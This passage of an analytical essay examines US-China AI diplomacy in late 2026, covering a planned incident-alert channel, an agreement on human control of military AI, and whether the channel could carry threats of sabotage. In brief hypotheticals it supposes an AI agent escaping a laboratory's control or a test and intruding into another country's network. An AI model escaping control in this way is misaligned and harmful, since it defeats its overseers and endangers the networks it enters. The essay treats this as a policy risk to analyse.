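B's failed training run would be an awkward case under any of these definitions. If B blamed its hardware, it would have nothing to report. If B suspected an intruder, it could ask A through the channel whether one of A's companies had lost control of an agent. A would then have to admit the sabotage, lie about it or refuse to answer.

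On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US–China Relations that the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the governments to compare how they test advanced models before release, and to keep human judgement in command of the technology. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also described a direct channel for the governments to alert each other to serious incidents, and warned that the two countries' interests would sometimes differ. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. It cited Christopher LaRoche, who had argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists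 that without shared criteria one side might mistake a technical event for an attack.

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met again, the American commerce department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected. The leaders met in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. According to Global Times (2026), Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. The Chinese summary of the meeting included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI. The United States had not yet published its own account when NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* appeared.

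The American version came in remarks to reporters. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that both presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. He also said that American laboratories had to stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement issued after the talks contained the military agreement. On the same day Trump announced that he and Xi would adopt "joint guardrails", but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Remarks like these can leave a poor record. If the two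 governments later disagreed about which military actions count as major, they would have no published text to consult.

Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The position in late November 2026 was as follows.

| Arrangement | What the governments have agreed | Whether it is operating | What is unspecified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on AI | Both announced it in writing in September, with another round due in November. | The leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen. It is unclear whether officials also held a separate round. | The agenda. Bessent mentioned model testing and human control, but China's September summary did not. |
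| Incident channel | Both announced it in writing in September. | There is no public confirmation that it has opened. | Who staffs it, which incidents qualify, what an alert must contain and what follows one. |
| Human control of major military actions | Bessent says the presidents agreed. | Neither government has announced a way to check. | Which actions count as major. |
| Joint guardrails | Trump says the presidents agreed. | No. | What they are and when they would apply. |

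Neither government has publicly proposed that both countries slow AI development. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. He had earlier asked American companies not to slow their work. In Shenzhen he said that the United States opposed anything that would "control or stifle" the technology. In his reported remarks, Xi called for safety and human control but didn't mention slower development.

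Either president would therefore find it hard to accept a demand to halt. Trump would have to reverse a position he has stated many times in public, which makes secrecy more valuable to him if he is the target of the demand. Xi would be giving in to a government that says it intends to stay ahead.

### Sending a threat through an incident channel

The channel's announced purpose is to warn about incidents. Published discussion of it covers accidents and attacks but makes no case for or against using it to coerce, so the arguments here are inferences from earlier hotlines and research on private threats.

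If both governments staff the channel as Triolo suggests, A's threat would arrive over a line B already trusts and be read by specialists who understand what a limit on computation means. B could not dismiss it as a hoax, and could immediately ask A what it meant.

Governments have also used such lines to make threats. During the Six-Day War, on 8 June 1967, President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft were heading towards the Egyptian coast because Israel had attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*. He didn't want the Soviets to misread the flights. Two days later the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used the same line to warn that the Soviet Union would act, with military force if necessary, unless Israel stopped its operations in Syria. Both governments went on using the hotline after the threat. On 31 October 2016 the Obama administration reportedly warned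 Moscow about election interference over a line the two countries had set up in 2013 for cyber incidents.

The 1967 precedent is weaker than it looks, because an AI incident channel depends on governments admitting their own accidents and the hotline did not. Suppose one of B's models escapes from a test and gets into a network in A. Reporting this makes it less likely that A will treat the intrusion as an attack. If that benefit is worth 10 to B and outweighs an embarrassment of 4, B gains 6 by being honest. Now suppose that A has begun to use such reports as grounds for demanding a halt, and that facing a demand would leave B 30 worse off. If B thinks the chance of a demand is above 20% (6/30), it will do better to say nothing. B would then be least likely to report the accidents that worry A most, since those are the most likely to lead to a demand.

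Mixing alerts with threats would also make honest alerts harder to interpret. "An agent from one of our laboratories may be in your network" is a useful warning if B believes that the channel carries only warnings. If A has used the channel to threaten sabotage, B could take the same sentence as a hint that A is responsible and will do worse. B might even close the channel in protest, leaving both governments without it when an accident was most likely to look like an attack.

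The case against using the channel for threats seems stronger while A has another way to reach B's leader. The American and Chinese presidents, for example, met three times between May and November 2026. A could deliver its demand through an envoy and leave the incident staff out of it. But if the leaders had stopped talking and A was about to attack, a threat sent over the wrong line would be better than an attack with no threat before it.
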